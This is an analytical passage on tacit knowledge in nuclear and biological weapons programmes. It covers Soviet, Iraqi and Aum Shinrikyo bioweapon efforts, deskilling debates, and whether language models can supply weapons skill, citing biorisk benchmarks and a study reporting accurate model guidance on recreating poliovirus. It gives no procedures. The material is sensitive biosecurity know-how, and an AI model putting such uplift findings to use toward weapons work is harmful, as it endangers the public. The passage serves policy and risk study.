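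TITANS probably did more to teach judgment. Its lectures mixed technical lessons with stories about designers who had failed embarrassingly, or had made a device work when their colleagues thought it couldn't. McNamara is mostly interested in how these stories made newcomers feel part of a community, but they probably also taught them which kinds of confidence had proved misplaced. The laboratories seem to have lost something close to this knowledge during the moratorium. Telling stories might have worked better for the designer who tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and failed.

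Students in the late 1990s had no tests to correct their judgment, but they learned from teachers whom tests had corrected. A designer who was thirty at the last test in September 1992 would be about sixty-four in 2026. As that generation retires, new designers will increasingly learn from people whose judgment no test explosion has checked.

### Changed more than lost

The sociologist Benjamin Sims, who works at Los Alamos, criticised MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007 for concentrating on designers and on the knowledge that experienced designers pass to novices. Sims argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that making a weapon depends on skill in negotiating between them. This negotiation continues as some specialties shrink and others grow. In his view, the laboratories' knowledge has been transformed more than lost.

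According to McNamara, a complicated test could involve hundreds of people, including physicists, machinists, geologists, drillers and crane operators, and she was sure that no one person had ever understood all of it. A physicist had to know what to ask a machinist, and how far to trust the answer, without being able to do the machinist's job. When such dealings go badly, they can delay the work. Part of the Fogbank delay came from a dispute over safety rules that the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle.

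If Sims is right, losing a few dozen designers would do less damage than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, because the other specialties would keep much of the knowledge and could help train replacements. Uninvention would still be possible if the specialties stopped working together on weapons. Individual experts might keep their skills in other industries, but nobody would know how to combine those skills. This is close to what Ritchie calls unmaking.

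Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, divides the history of weapons science into three periods, which he calls charismatic, routine and virtual, though he admits that the scheme is close to contrived (Gusterson 2005). In the virtual period, after testing ended, scientists had new problems to solve. They used modern physics to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and rewrote old two-dimensional computer programs to run in three dimensions on new machines. A scientist who reinterprets old data may learn things about a test that the people who conducted it never knew.

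Some of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore found stewardship boring, and one compared it to polishing turds. McNamara found little boredom among the designers she knew at Los Alamos. The difference could matter because a skill survives only if able people want to spend years learning it. But neither ethnographer tried to measure how well anyone could design a weapon.

The word "transformed" also leaves out some real losses. The groups that built instruments for underground tests had been among the most powerful at Los Alamos. By 2000 the average age in their division was forty-nine, and most members of one group had retired within four years. McNamara suggests that the specialists' worry about lost knowledge was partly about lost status. That may be so, but later evidence that the country would struggle to resume full testing suggests they were right that knowledge in their own specialty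 was being lost.

Sims's argument therefore seems right about the weapons complex as a whole but too optimistic about some of its parts. Much of the old knowledge of how to look after nuclear weapons has changed rather than disappeared, but Americans have lost a good deal of what they knew in 1992 about testing them in Nevada.

### Language models and the archives

Los Alamos now has a classified library, the National Security Research Center, which is far better equipped than the archivists of the 1990s were. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020), the library's magazine, describes six digitising laboratories and material from the start of the nuclear programme onwards, including scientists' handwritten notebooks and blueprints of the first atomic weapons. According to *The Vault* (2024), the center's librarians, archivists and historians also serve other weapons sites and partners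 in the Defense Department.

Once documents like these are digital, a language model can find a relevant passage in a report with an uninformative title, or connect two accounts of the same problem that use different words. This might have saved time with Fogbank, where the new production team had failures similar to ones the original scientists had noted. A model with access to those notes might have quickly matched them to the new failures and helped investigators see where to look.

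A model could not have looked up the cause, because no one had written it down. If the old records had included enough measurements from good and bad batches, a model might have suggested a cause from the pattern, and someone would then have had to try it in the plant. But the agency had kept few records. A model can recover information that is scattered across an archive, and sometimes information that is only implied, but it can do little if the relevant conditions were never recorded.

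The retired scientist's annotations matter for the same reason. Without his notes, a model may give a young designer a clear explanation based on a doubtful reading from the 1980s, which the notes would have allowed it to flag. Transcripts of Sandia's films would give a model the veterans' words but not what they pointed at or handled while they spoke.

A model trained on the archives would also raise the objection that critics made to the searchable network in 1999, because anyone who copied it might get much of the archive's contents in a convenient form. Laboratories also can no longer test the model's advice by setting off a nuclear explosion. During the moratorium, people trusted calculations more when nothing could contradict them, and designers who have never seen a prediction fail could come to trust a model's fluent answers in the same way.

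The old tests offer a partial remedy. A laboratory could withhold some of the results from a model and from new designers, ask both to predict them, and compare their predictions with the records. This would give the designers something closer to the exam that McNamara's interviewee said they lacked. It would work best for weapons like those tested before 1992, and less well for changes caused by decades of ageing, which the old tests could not have covered.

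## Biological weapons and the dispute over how much skill they demand

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which hardly anyone but a government can produce. Biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms or the poisons they make, require nothing so scarce. Smaller teams can work on them, and many people learn related skills in civilian biology. If these weapons also take little skill to make, few practical barriers remain, so the argument about tacit knowledge matters even more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

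American officials have often assumed that the skill barrier is low and falling. In 2009 a National Security Council strategy predicted that barriers of technical expertise and cost would continue to decline. Daniel Gerstein, a former Homeland Security official, wrote in 2015 that the world was "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist turned social scientist, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who trained as an economist, did much to extend the sociologists' argument to biology. Both think analysts count materials, equipment and published papers but overlook skill and organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ouagrham-Gormley argued that these intangible factors hold back small programmes as well as large ones. Covert programmes suffer most, because secrecy stops people from sharing what they know. She published a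 book under the same title in 2014, which Eden, Egert and colleagues debated with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016).

### How biology differs from the nuclear case

In a nuclear programme, the wait for fissile material can make it hard to tell how long the bomb took to design. Biological programmes have no such wait, so their progress should depend more directly on what their staff can do. This makes them, in principle, a better test of how much skill matters, but much of that advantage disappears in practice because they have no equivalent of a first nuclear test to show when they have succeeded.

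Another difference, according to Ouagrham-Gormley, is that nuclear weapons rely on materials with predictable physical properties, whereas organisms evolve and respond to how people handle them. A procedure that worked in one laboratory may therefore need adjusting in the next, and scientists rarely record such adjustments. This is a good reason to expect more tacit knowledge in biology, but it doesn't show that nobody could write the knowledge down. Brewers and vaccine manufacturers also work with living things and have standardised a great deal.

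Civilian science matters most to whether biological weapons can be uninvented. Universities, hospitals and drug companies keep biological skills in use on a much larger scale than a civil nuclear industry keeps nuclear ones, so the general skills won't die out. A country could lose only the skills specific to weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks these are considerable, because the hardest work comes after a programme has obtained an organism. She also thinks scientists can't easily transfer their expertise between branches of biology.

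Weapons work is also hard to distinguish from peaceful research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans agents that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its work is for. Other countries would therefore see fewer signs if a state tried to rearm.

Hymans read the book as arguing that biological weapons are at least as difficult to produce as nuclear ones. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had claimed only that the difficulties differ.

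### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention, and kept it secret. Ouagrham-Gormley spent two years in Kazakhstan studying what remained of it, and Vogel studied a former production plant there.

The evidence closest to Collins's laser study comes from weapons work that moved between sites. According to Eden and colleagues, both the Soviet Union and the United States suffered long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they transferred development or production to new places or teams. For instance, according to Ouagrham-Gormley, the anthrax that leaked from a plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was still under development, and staff finished the production process only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

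Such transfers are in one respect better evidence than the attempts to copy a foreign bomb, because both sites belonged to a state that wanted the second to succeed, and nobody had to work from stolen papers. But the programme was so secretive that the receiving site may have lacked documents as well as experience. As with the British bomb, we can't tell from the delays how much of the missing knowledge was tacit.

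Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, concluded from the Kazakh plant that making a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. Some of the necessary skill lay in the accumulated experience of the plant's workers. After the Soviet collapse, the United States set up assistance programmes to keep these people from selling their services. Vogel's earlier article, *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), asked how quickly such scientists' knowledge fades once they stop, and said that new measures were needed to find out. The question is a practical application of MacKenzie and Spinardi's premise about dying skills. If the knowledge fades within a few years, a scientist who left weapons work in 1992 soon posed a much smaller risk.

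Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of the Soviet programme's trouble on how the state organised it. The KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions, which served the state, had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Staff concentrated on following procedure, and sometimes faked results. Managers split projects among distant sites, so a discovery at one often did not reach the others. By the 1960s the programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. In its last two decades it received enormous resources but failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

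Hymans asked how the badly run Soviet programme had accomplished anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists could not hide from Saddam Hussein. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that progress came from a few facility directors and politicians who worked around the system. She added that South Africa's programme was completely free of political and military control, and that its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

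Her answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a bad system explains the failures and exceptional people explain the successes, almost any result would fit. Montgomery made the related point that, because the whole Soviet complex worked so poorly, its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence that a better-run programme would also fail.

### Three small programmes and one large one

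Ouagrham-Gormley compared the Soviet programme with four others. She counts a programme as successful if it produced a working weapon that could cause mass casualties when delivered. The table gives her verdicts, along with reasons for failure or disappointment that have little to do with tacit knowledge.

| Programme | Working weapon? | Other reasons for its troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Yes, at enormous cost | Secrecy, political interference, scattered sites |
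| United States | Yes, but not one that suited the military | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation |
| Iraq | No | Party loyalists replaced scientists; violence; interruptions |
| South Africa | No | The director diverted resources |
| Aum Shinrikyo | No | Loyalty counted for more than competence; fear; a forced move |

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the only terrorist group among them. It had money and years of relative peace, and Ouagrham-Gormley says it operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. It tried to develop several biological agents and failed with all of them. Security worries led it to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, which set the work back, and she attributes the setback to a loss of tacit knowledge. If the same people moved, the knowledge they lost must have depended on the old place and equipment. The makers of Fogbank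 seem to have lost knowledge in the same way when their plant closed.

The cult did make a chemical nerve agent, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its chemical and biological projects had the same leader, money and style of management. Bad management can't have made every kind of technical work impossible for Aum, so something about the biological work was probably harder for its members. But they may have lacked ordinary textbook knowledge rather than tacit knowledge, and the cult may not have put equal effort into both projects.

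Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy biological weapons were to make was disinformation, meant to lure terrorists into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his group had become interested in them because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to publicise the difficulties. Montgomery wondered whether it might be better to let such groups fail. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another, and that the United States has a poor record of telling the two apart.

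### How good does a weapon have to be?

Hymans's main criticism was that the book does not make clear what counts as success. Armies want a weapon they can aim, that works quickly and predictably, and that spares their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a lot of people can do without most of this. Hymans thought the leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, even though the Soviet military still had years of work to do on its anthrax weapon.

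Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident, and that an agent isn't a weapon until its makers have processed it and tested how to spread it. That is a reasonable way to decide which countries had biological weapons, but it doesn't resolve Hymans's worry. The leak came from a state facility with a large trained staff, so it is weak evidence of what an amateur could do. But it suggests that a programme can become very dangerous long before it produces a weapon the military would accept, and that causing a disaster may take less effort than the superpowers' decades of work would imply. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the same concession about crude nuclear weapons.

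The definition also affects how many small-scale efforts count as failures. South Africa's programme was meant to make assassination weapons, and Hymans notes that death squads used them extensively. Ouagrham-Gormley left out the salmonella attack by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon because it was crude and local. Both cases show that people with modest aims have succeeded, though not that mass-casualty weapons are easy to make.

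### Has biology been deskilled?

"Deskilling" is the claim that techniques which once took years to learn are becoming routine, so that people with little training can use them. Its supporters point to ready-made kits, companies that do difficult steps for a fee, and the growing number of students and hobbyists who learn laboratory work.

Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) describes a London workshop where two speakers presented opposing models of how biotechnology develops. Gerald Epstein, then a Homeland Security official, presented a "biotech revolution" model, in which knowledge and equipment spread quickly and the threat grows with them. Vogel sides with the sociologist Paul Martin, who presented a "biotech evolution" model based on case studies, some of which followed a technology for twenty or thirty years. Martin found that new biotechnologies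 typically took about 35 years to become useful, and that the successful ones grew out of decades of collaboration.

Martin's figure doesn't settle the matter, though, because it comes from commercial products, as Vogel acknowledges. Companies have to invent a product and find a market for it as well as learn the technique. Someone with a harmful purpose could wait until civilian scientists had made a technique reliable and then use it, so slow innovation may only delay deskilling.

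The word also covers changes with different consequences. A kit builds some of the skill into a product, so its buyer needs less. A company that performs a step for customers still needs skilled staff. A training course increases the number of people who can do the work, but it doesn't make the work easier for people who haven't taken it. Officials who speak of a falling barrier often treat these changes as the same. Ouagrham-Gormley objects mainly to the idea that equipment and its instructions contain all the knowledge needed to use them, which she calls the fallacy of treating technology as a black box. Her objection applies less to training, which gives people real skills.

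Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether the argument would still hold with newer tools such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, when the book was nearly finished. She thought the answer depended on which skills CRISPR required and which it made unnecessary. That is a better question than whether biology in general has become easy, and it has to be answered separately for each technique.

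### What the published syntheses proved

In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made poliovirus from commercially available materials, without using any natural virus. Members of Congress objected to the publication, and many people concluded that terrorists could make the virus too. Vogel studied how the team had done it and found that the materials were fairly easy to buy, but that the experiment worked only after the scientists had learned to judge by eye and their other senses when one preparation was ready. She reports that people without this experience failed to repeat the work even with written instructions and free access to the materials, and that even the few virologists who specialise in polio found it difficult.

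Her other example is a bacterial genome that the J. Craig Venter Institute built and described in 2008. The work took several years, ten researchers and help from three specialist companies. Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar point about a controversial influenza experiment, whose researchers spent ten years preparing and four years on the research, and reported it in eight pages.

So these experiments mostly showed that experts could do what they had set out to do, and gave no evidence that a beginner could do the same. Everyone else also learned from them that the task was possible and roughly which route had worked, the kind of information that had been valuable to later nuclear programmes.

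The sceptics' use of these cases has weaknesses too. Pioneers spend much of their time on dead ends that a follower can avoid, so fourteen years is not an estimate of how long a copy would take. The failed attempts to repeat the polio work are stronger evidence, and closely resemble what happened with the laser. Judging how strong would require knowing how many people tried, for how long, and whether they could ask the original team questions. Recognising when a preparation is ready may also, like greasing the sapphire thread, depend on judgment only until somebody finds a way to measure it.

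Deskilling is a claim about change over time, so testing it would require repeated attempts at the same task over the years. A single experiment from 2002 or 2008 can show only how much skill the task took then. Vogel stresses how little anyone knows about the details of this work. According to NC State, where she was teaching, she did not think synthetic biology was ripe for terrorists to exploit, but she considered this lack of knowledge a security problem in itself.

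An American advisory board at first opposed publishing the influenza experiment. It reversed its decision after flu researchers met at the World Health Organization and important details came out that the board had not heard. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that panels judging such work should include people who practise the technique, because they know what a paper leaves out.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

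The strongest recent argument against the skill barrier comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments of AI models create false confidence by assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

They support this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and with scientists' past work documenting how to produce viruses. From these precedents they list what makes a technical project succeed, and claim that a language model can put each element into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about recreating poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and that the usual tests miss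 this.

The Norwegian case shows that difficult chemistry doesn't always take an apprenticeship, assuming that the man had no expert beside him. But it is a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. It also may not carry over to biology, where Aum Shinrikyo failed despite succeeding in chemistry.

Brent and McKelvey's test case is the virus that Vogel had used to argue the opposite. Vogel reports that people failed when they worked from written instructions, and Brent and McKelvey report that a model's instructions were correct. The two findings are compatible because correct instructions can still fail to teach a skill, as Polanyi's formula for cycling does. Showing that a model can remove the skill barrier would require someone without the relevant experience to succeed in the lab with a model's help, which Brent and McKelvey's dialogues did not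 test.

They may still be partly right. A printed protocol covers only the questions its author foresaw. A model that responds to a user's description of what went wrong might supply some of the relational knowledge that a protocol omits, though this would depend on the user noticing the right things.

In the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares side mostly with the sceptics on laboratory work. They find that AI models help mainly with tasks done on a computer, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They cite a randomised laboratory trial in which novices with AI models did not do significantly better. Brent and McKelvey posted a version of their paper in June 2025, months before the trial's results appeared, so it isn't a response to the trial, although Chan and colleagues describe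 it as a subsequent analysis.

Other institutions are more worried. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, and says that models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These safeguards were a precaution and don't show that the models provided such help.

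### Five programmes and a lot of secrecy

The historical case for a high barrier rests largely on five programmes, four of them run by states. All but the American one had to hide from the law or from inspectors for at least part of their existence, and each had several problems. Montgomery asked for a table comparing all five on every factor in Ouagrham-Gormley's theory. Ouagrham-Gormley declined because the factors interact in complex ways. That is a fair answer, but it also means that nobody can say how much of any failure was due to missing skill.

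Much of the evidence is also second-hand. According to a National Defense University paper, top officials made the main Soviet decisions, and some details are known only because military scientists talked to civilian colleagues. The former weapons scientists interviewed by scholars may have had reasons to stress how rare their skills were, as the American bomb designers did. Officials who warn that anyone could make a biological weapon also have an interest, since the United States has spent tens of billions of dollars on defences against an attack.

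The absence of a large biological attack does not by itself show that such weapons require rare skill, because groups may not have tried to make them. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that when he lectured on how such weapons could be made, someone in the audience almost always asked why, if it was so easy, nobody had carried out a large attack. He had no answer that satisfied him until he read Ouagrham-Gormley. Skill is probably part of the answer, but Philip Egert, another of her reviewers, points out that terrorists can usually do more harm, sooner and more reliably, by conventional means.

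On balance, the history gives good reason to doubt that untrained people could make a biological weapon with only papers and equipment, but much less reason to think that trained people would be stopped. Chan and colleagues say that lack of expertise still holds back lone actors, whom they distinguish from organised groups that can pool their skills and from insiders who already work in a laboratory. Gerstein's rogue microbiologist would be an insider. Ouagrham-Gormley's best reply is that such a person has only one of the many skills a mass-casualty weapon needs, and would still have to find colleagues and keep them working together in secret. That obstacle shrinks each time a kit, service or machine replaces one of those skills, because the insider then needs fewer colleagues.

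## What a model trained on text can learn of each kind

A biologist who wanted to make a weapon would need other people's skills as well as her own, and a language model might stand in for some of those people. A short argument suggests that it couldn't supply the part of their knowledge that matters most:

1. A language model learns only from text.
2. Tacit knowledge is not in text.
3. Therefore a language model cannot have tacit knowledge.

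Models learn mostly from text during pretraining, though many now learn from images too. Developers can also obtain new text from experts, which can include relational knowledge that the experts had no other reason to write down. For example, OpenAI (2025) gave a copy of its freely downloadable gpt-oss model extra training on biological data from human experts to test how dangerous malicious users could make it.

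The claim that tacit knowledge is not in text may mean that no document states the knowledge, or that all the documents together don't contain enough evidence to work it out. The argument depends on the second, stronger claim, but the usual examples of tacit knowledge support only the first.

### Relational knowledge: what no single document states

Suppose that in 1971 a hundred laser builders had each written a letter about their attempts. Half mentioned in passing that the capacitor stood on the bench, and the other half that it hung in a frame. They all reported whether the laser had worked, but none suggested that the result was connected to the capacitor's position.

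In pretraining, a model incurs a penalty for each word it predicts, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If half the lasers worked, a model that ignored the capacitor would give "worked" and "failed" a probability of one half each, and its penalty would be ln 2, or about 0.69 per letter. Now suppose that nine in ten of the lasers with a capacitor on the bench failed, and nine in ten of the others worked. A model that had picked up this pattern would have an average penalty of

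−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so it comes to associate the capacitor's position with failure, even though no letter mentions a connection. If a builder later described his failed laser to the model, it might advise him to move the capacitor, even if it had no information about why the position matters.

The same process can draw on passing remarks in papers, complaints about failed runs and answers to other people's questions. But it only works if people write about the detail that matters, and the makers of Fogbank did not. A hundred letters would also have little influence among trillions of words, so a model might never learn a pattern that rare.

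A model may also learn the wrong pattern. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes an image-recognition program that seemed to identify horses well but was relying on a watermark on all the training pictures of horses. A model trained on the laser letters could make a similar mistake. Builders who hung the capacitor in a frame had usually visited a working laboratory, so the model might associate success with the visit and recommend a visit.

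How much relational knowledge a model can recover therefore depends on how much practitioners write in public. Civilian biologists write a lot about failed experiments, but nuclear weapons designers write classified reports, so a model trained on public text has far less to learn from. The same is presumably true of the steps in a biological programme that have no civilian use. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that people get tacit knowledge either by working with someone who has it or by re-creating it through practice. Using a model to piece it together from scattered texts would be a third way, at least for relational knowledge.

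### Experts who couldn't describe what they did

In an experiment on tutoring, a model found something in experts' behaviour that the experts had not included in their own account of it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used records of online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each record ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide for responding to mistakes.

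Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it write its own guide. They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics one of several guides, or none, and asked them to reply to new mistakes. They kept the answers of 456 people, and GPT-4o scored these from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, novices scored on average 0.84 points below the experts. With the guide from the interviews, the gap was 0.43 points, and with the model's guide it disappeared.

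The improvement depended on the records. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without them, from its training alone, novices did no better than with the experts' guide. The improvement came mainly from caring. The guide GPT-4o wrote from the records included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among many. The experts evidently did this more consistently than their description implied.

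There are reasons to be cautious about the result. A language model did the scoring and may favour replies that follow a language model's advice. If a few minutes with a guide can bring a beginner level with an expert teacher, the scores probably miss much of what makes the teacher an expert. And "acknowledge the pupil's effort" would have been easy to write down, so this was relational knowledge that experts had failed to emphasise.

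Tutoring by text is also an unusually easy case, because the written record contains almost everything the tutor did. A record of someone building a laser would leave out most of what happened at the bench. But the experiment undermines the idea that a model can learn only what experts can explain. If experts leave good records of their work, a model may be able to describe that work better than they can.

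### Somatic knowledge: describing a skill and having it

A model can learn a lot about a bodily skill without having the skill. It can state Polanyi's formula for cycling and pass on whatever cycling instructors have written, but it can't ride, because it has no body.

This matters less than it might seem, because someone with a laboratory can learn to do the physical work herself. She still has to practise, but she can learn from a description what to practise, what a good result looks like and which mistakes are common. Only experiments with people at a bench can show how much this shortens the learning.

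Some skills that seem bodily depend partly on looking. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the grease on their sapphire thread by eye. A model that accepts images could perhaps learn to tell too much grease from the right amount, given enough labelled photographs. It would have the visual part of the skill, but someone would still have to apply the grease.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight AI companies test their models for biological dangers. They found that multiple-choice tests and trials in which people write plans with a model's help generally don't measure somatic knowledge. They suspect sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, because expert virologists don't seem to regard it as a much bigger obstacle than others. This is weak evidence, since experts may no longer notice the manual skills they use every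 day.

### Collective knowledge: reading about physicists and living among them

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that learning from written text differs from being socialised. Scientists absorb much of their collective tacit knowledge by talking in small, closed groups of specialists who trust one another. Models have no access to this talk, in which new ideas circulate long before anyone publishes them.

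Their main example comes from a 2014 study. Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They recognised it as fringe science and ignored it, even though its author was a physics professor who, one of them said, clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. Collins listed eight reasons, seven of which came from the physicists themselves. For instance, the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a cause that most physicists had long stopped taking seriously.

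A program could easily check some of these reasons, such as the author's record or the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows how much self-citation should count as suspicious, and note that their own paper often cites Collins. They accept that a model might reach similar judgments from patterns in written physics. But they argue that a purely statistical preference for what most physicists write would exclude every radical idea, whereas physicists do consider some odd ideas, especially from colleagues they respect.

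This study shows how physicists judge a paper, but Collins and Thorne did not give the paper to a model, so the study doesn't show whether a model would judge it differently. A fair test would use new papers that nobody had yet discussed in writing, have specialists sort them into those worth reading and those to ignore, and see whether models sorted them the same way.

They tried two other prompts on panels of models in April 2025. Every model denied that vaccines cause autism, which the researchers attribute to the firm consensus in the written record and perhaps to corrections by developers. The other prompt was a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning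 the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

All 20 models recommended swapping, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did consider it. But Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 answers they received, including two that said only yes or no, and those two people may have overlooked the goat's value as the models did. The people had also just had the original puzzle explained to them, which may have encouraged them to look for what was different.

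The models probably had all the facts they needed, since it is common knowledge that goats give milk and cars need petrol, but they failed to treat those facts as relevant. The missing skill is quite close to what Collins means by collective knowledge, which includes judging what matters in a situation, though one puzzle can't show how general the failure is.

Newer models may well notice the goat. Collins and Thorne expect this, because people will discuss the puzzle and later models will learn from the discussion. They explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the usual advice even when the doors were glass and the contestant could see the car, but later versions got it right. On their account, a newer model would pass the apocalypse test only because of what people had since written. Repeating the published prompt therefore couldn't show whether they are right.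 Testers would need new puzzles that they kept off the internet.

A bigger difficulty for their view is that models have become fluent in several natural languages, Collins's standard example of collective knowledge, by training mostly on text. Collins and Thorne grant that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI did to being embedded in society, but regard the result as mimicry. Good mimicry may be enough for someone who wants help with an experiment. A model can apparently learn a great deal of a community's collective knowledge from what its members do in writing, but it has no access to what they only say aloud. Senior weapons designers, for example, train their juniors with harsh criticism that is mostly spoken and also secret.

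This may change as models learn to handle speech. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model that learns a specialty by listening to specialists, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack the general training in physics that those scientists had before they specialised.

### Another meaning of "tacit"

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but she takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. On this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour, but it doesn't store the rule in a form that an observer could read off. A system doesn't have tacit knowledge of a rule just because it behaves as if it followed the rule.

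Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which Budding thinks is clearly true of words. Second, inputs that concern the same fact must pass through a shared internal mechanism. For example, one mechanism should produce "Paris" whether the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands or which city to visit to see it. A system that had memorised the answer to each question separately would give the same answers without meeting this condition. Third, inputs with related meanings must share a property that sends them to the shared mechanism.

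Davies thought that neural networks failed the last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, such as "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" and in "drinking coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to route related inputs through the same mechanism.

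Budding's main evidence, which she calls preliminary, is an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They found where a model seemed to store the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the numbers there so that its answer became "Berlin". Its answers to other questions changed too, and its description of a walk to the tower now included passing the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each answer separately, changing one should not have affected the others.

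Davies's conclusion is compatible with that of Collins and Thorne because she defines tacit knowledge by how a system stores it, whereas Collins defines it by how people pass it on and whether anyone has put it into words. Guidebooks give the location of the Eiffel Tower, so for Collins that knowledge is explicit, but a model can know it tacitly in Davies's sense. A model could hold every published fact about gravitational waves in this way and still know nothing of what physicists tell one another in informal conversation.

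Davies's sense of tacit knowledge still bears on the argument that models can't have any. Budding cites fairly strong evidence that models learn rules of grammar. Native speakers follow these rules without being able to state them, and most texts conform to them without stating them. So models are probably not limited to reproducing what somebody has already stated. A model would have to learn about the capacitor from the laser letters in the same way it learns grammar.

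### Written tests of tacit knowledge

The best-known test meant to measure a model's tacit knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory problems, and tried to choose ones whose answers nobody could find online. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements. A person or model gets credit for a question only by selecting all the true statements and none of the false ones.

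According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas. The score is this low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the person judges every statement in the question correctly. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). A score of 55 per cent would require judging each statement correctly about 89 per cent of the time. The experts therefore knew more than a score of 22 per cent suggests, but a model that scores 55 per cent is still clearly ahead of them.

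Models have reached that level. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the virologists. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 per cent on its own version of the test, and SecureBio measured 53.5 per cent.

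OpenAI also has an unpublished test of 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons, which it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions are meant to be answerable only by people who know others in the field or can track down a paper's authors. Others are meant for people who have tried a procedure themselves. OpenAI reports that a PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a higher score, 80 per cent, because it pools what different people know. Every model tested in 2025 beat the individual expert's score, but none beat the pooled score.

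The table shows the best results of the GPT-5.6 models on these tests and two others. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used, introduced mistakes and described what went wrong as a result. ProtocolQA is similar but uses published procedures.

| Test | Format | Expert baseline | Best GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 350, select all true statements | 22.1% (average) | 55.5% |
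| Gryphon questions | 60, four choices each | 80% (consensus) | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answers | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.0% |
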